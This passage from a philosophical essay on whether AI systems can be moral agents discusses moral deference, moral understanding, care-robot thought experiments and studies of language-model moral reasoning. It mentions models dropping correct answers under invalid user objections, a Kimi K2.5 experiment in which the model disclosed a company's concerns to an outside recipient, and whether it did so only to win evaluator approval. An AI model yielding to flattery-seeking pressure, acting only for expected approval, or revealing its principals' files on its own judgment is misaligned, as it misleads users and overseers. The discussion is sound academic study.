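Gudmunsen himself denies that the machine is a moral agent, because it relies on *moral deference*, which means treating someone else's moral verdict as settling the matter. He uses Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but comes to believe, solely on a trustworthy friend's word, that it is wrong. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring in this way, although nobody would object if Eleanor trusted her friend about a train timetable.

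Hills's explanation of what has gone wrong is that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. Others say a belief acquired this way doesn't express Eleanor's own character, so she isn't autonomous in acting on it. Another explanation is that it is very hard to tell who is an expert on morality.

Gudmunsen thinks the machine's problem isn't a lack of understanding, because anything that responds adequately to moral reasons must understand them. But earlier he allows that the machine might be unable to identify or understand the reasons it responds to, which seems more plausible because the machine only matches situations and copies actions. He mainly argues that deference undermines autonomy, and that a machine without autonomy can't be responsible for what it does. He suggests the same may be true of systems that learn from human feedback and, less certainly, of language models.

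This argument is hasty if it relies only on where a system's moral views came from. Eleanor defers because her friend's word settles the question for her regardless of her other evidence. If she later worked out for herself what was wrong with eating meat, and kept her view when her friend changed his mind, she would no longer be deferring. The approval robot defers to the staff in this sense, because its conduct changes whenever theirs would. The refusal robot doesn't, even if it first learned to respect refusals through staff approval.

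### Does the robot understand why?

Hills lists six abilities that someone needs in order to understand why something is right or wrong. Semler uses the list to assess AI systems. For the care robot, the conclusion is that it should withhold the sedative, and the explanation is that Ruth made an informed decision to refuse it. To understand this, the robot must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it should withhold the sedative;
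2. explain this in its own words;
3. conclude from Ruth's decision that it should withhold the sedative;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as when a patient refuses a bath;
5. give Ruth's decision as the explanation when told that withholding the sedative is right;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

The rule robot fails the fourth requirement if its rule covers only drugs. A language model could probably do well on the first two and last two requirements by producing sensible explanations. But if engineers attached one to the rule robot, its explanations wouldn't stop the robot from giving Ruth the sedative whenever her chart was out of date. To understand its action, the robot must reach its conclusion because of the reason it gives.

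Huck lacks some of these abilities too. He can't explain why helping Jim is right, because he thinks it is wrong. If moral worth requires understanding of this kind, Huck's action has no moral worth, and Arpaly's supporters would take that as a reason to reject the requirement. Semler also describes Sliwa's rival account, on which moral understanding is a matter of knowing right from wrong, and people can know that something is wrong without being able to say why. On this account, a robot that made reliable judgements but explained them badly could have moral understanding, but Huck would still lack it in this case because he misjudges whether helping Jim is right.

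### Do language models respond to the facts or the wording?

Language models can explain their moral verdicts, so researchers can test them in ways that they can't test AlphaZero. Semler reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024. In one, researchers gave models moral dilemmas and asked them to choose the four most important considerations from a list. The researchers reported that GPT-4 reasoned at about the level of graduate students. In another, people rated ChatGPT's responses to moral scenarios above those written by humans. But in a third, models often abandoned correct answers when a user raised invalid objections.

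The models in these experiments are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. Semler's doubts about their successes are less dated. She points out that the training data may have included very similar dilemmas, and that a model can name a consideration without having used it to reach its verdict. Similarly, the prudent shopkeeper could explain why fair prices are right even though he charges them out of self-interest.

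A better experiment would vary the facts and the wording separately. Suppose a model says that a nurse should withhold a sedative because the patient "refused it after the nurse explained what it was for". The verdict should stay the same if we write instead that the patient "turned it down once she had heard what it was for", but change if we replace "refused" with "accepted". A model that changed its verdict in 80 of 100 cases when the facts changed would look impressive, but much less so if it also changed its verdict in 60 of 100 cases when only the wording changed.

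Aditya and Gerson's experiment with Kimi K2.5 is more useful than a test of verdicts because it tested what the model did. The ethical content of the company's files made a large difference to whether Kimi disclosed concerns, which is the effect we would look for on Arpaly's view.

It is less clear which moral consideration Kimi was responding to. The recipient's financial stake in the company also seemed to matter, which seems to count against Kimi if the surveillance is the only moral issue. But misleading people who have money at stake is also wrong, and Kimi might have been responding partly to that.

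We also can't tell from the experiment whether Kimi resembles the kind shopkeeper or the prudent one. Its training may have rewarded it for raising ethical concerns, so it might have disclosed them because it expected approval. Researchers could test this by giving Kimi good evidence that its evaluators would prefer silence, while leaving the files unchanged. If the disclosures stopped, expected approval would be the more likely explanation. If they continued at about the same rate, Kimi would look more like the robot that respects Ruth's refusal during the night shift.

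### Acting wrongly and being responsible

Suppose a care robot gives Ruth the sedative after she has refused it. Semler thinks the robot could have done something wrong without deserving blame. A *deontic moral agent* can act rightly or wrongly, while a *responsible moral agent* can also deserve blame for its actions.

To be a deontic agent, a system must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. A lion has no moral concepts, so it does nothing wrong when it kills a gazelle. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, even though we don't hold her responsible as we would an adult. Semler thinks full responsibility also requires responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

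A robot that had moral concepts but not moral understanding could therefore wrong Ruth without being to blame. The hospital might be to blame for using such a robot, but Semler thinks there could still be a wrong action for which nobody is responsible. If the robot had no moral concepts, giving Ruth the drug would be bad for her but would not be a wrong action by the robot, and we could judge only the hospital's conduct.

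Acting rightly for the right reasons doesn't fit neatly into either category. Semler describes a psychopath who knows that certain actions are wrong but isn't moved by moral considerations. He is a deontic agent but doesn't do the right thing for the right reasons. She accepts that Huck responds to moral reasons but denies that he deserves praise, because his moral understanding isn't developed enough. On Semler's view, a robot like Huck could therefore satisfy step (6) of the argument, in the sense of acting rightly for the right reasons, without deserving credit. On Arpaly's view, it would also deserve credit.

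Semler argues that existing AI systems aren't even deontic agents, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. Someone who thinks that AlphaZero acts for reasons will disagree, but can still accept that it isn't a moral agent. AlphaZero lacks the moral concepts that Semler requires, and it can't respond to right-making features, as Arpaly requires, because it represents only positions and moves in a game.
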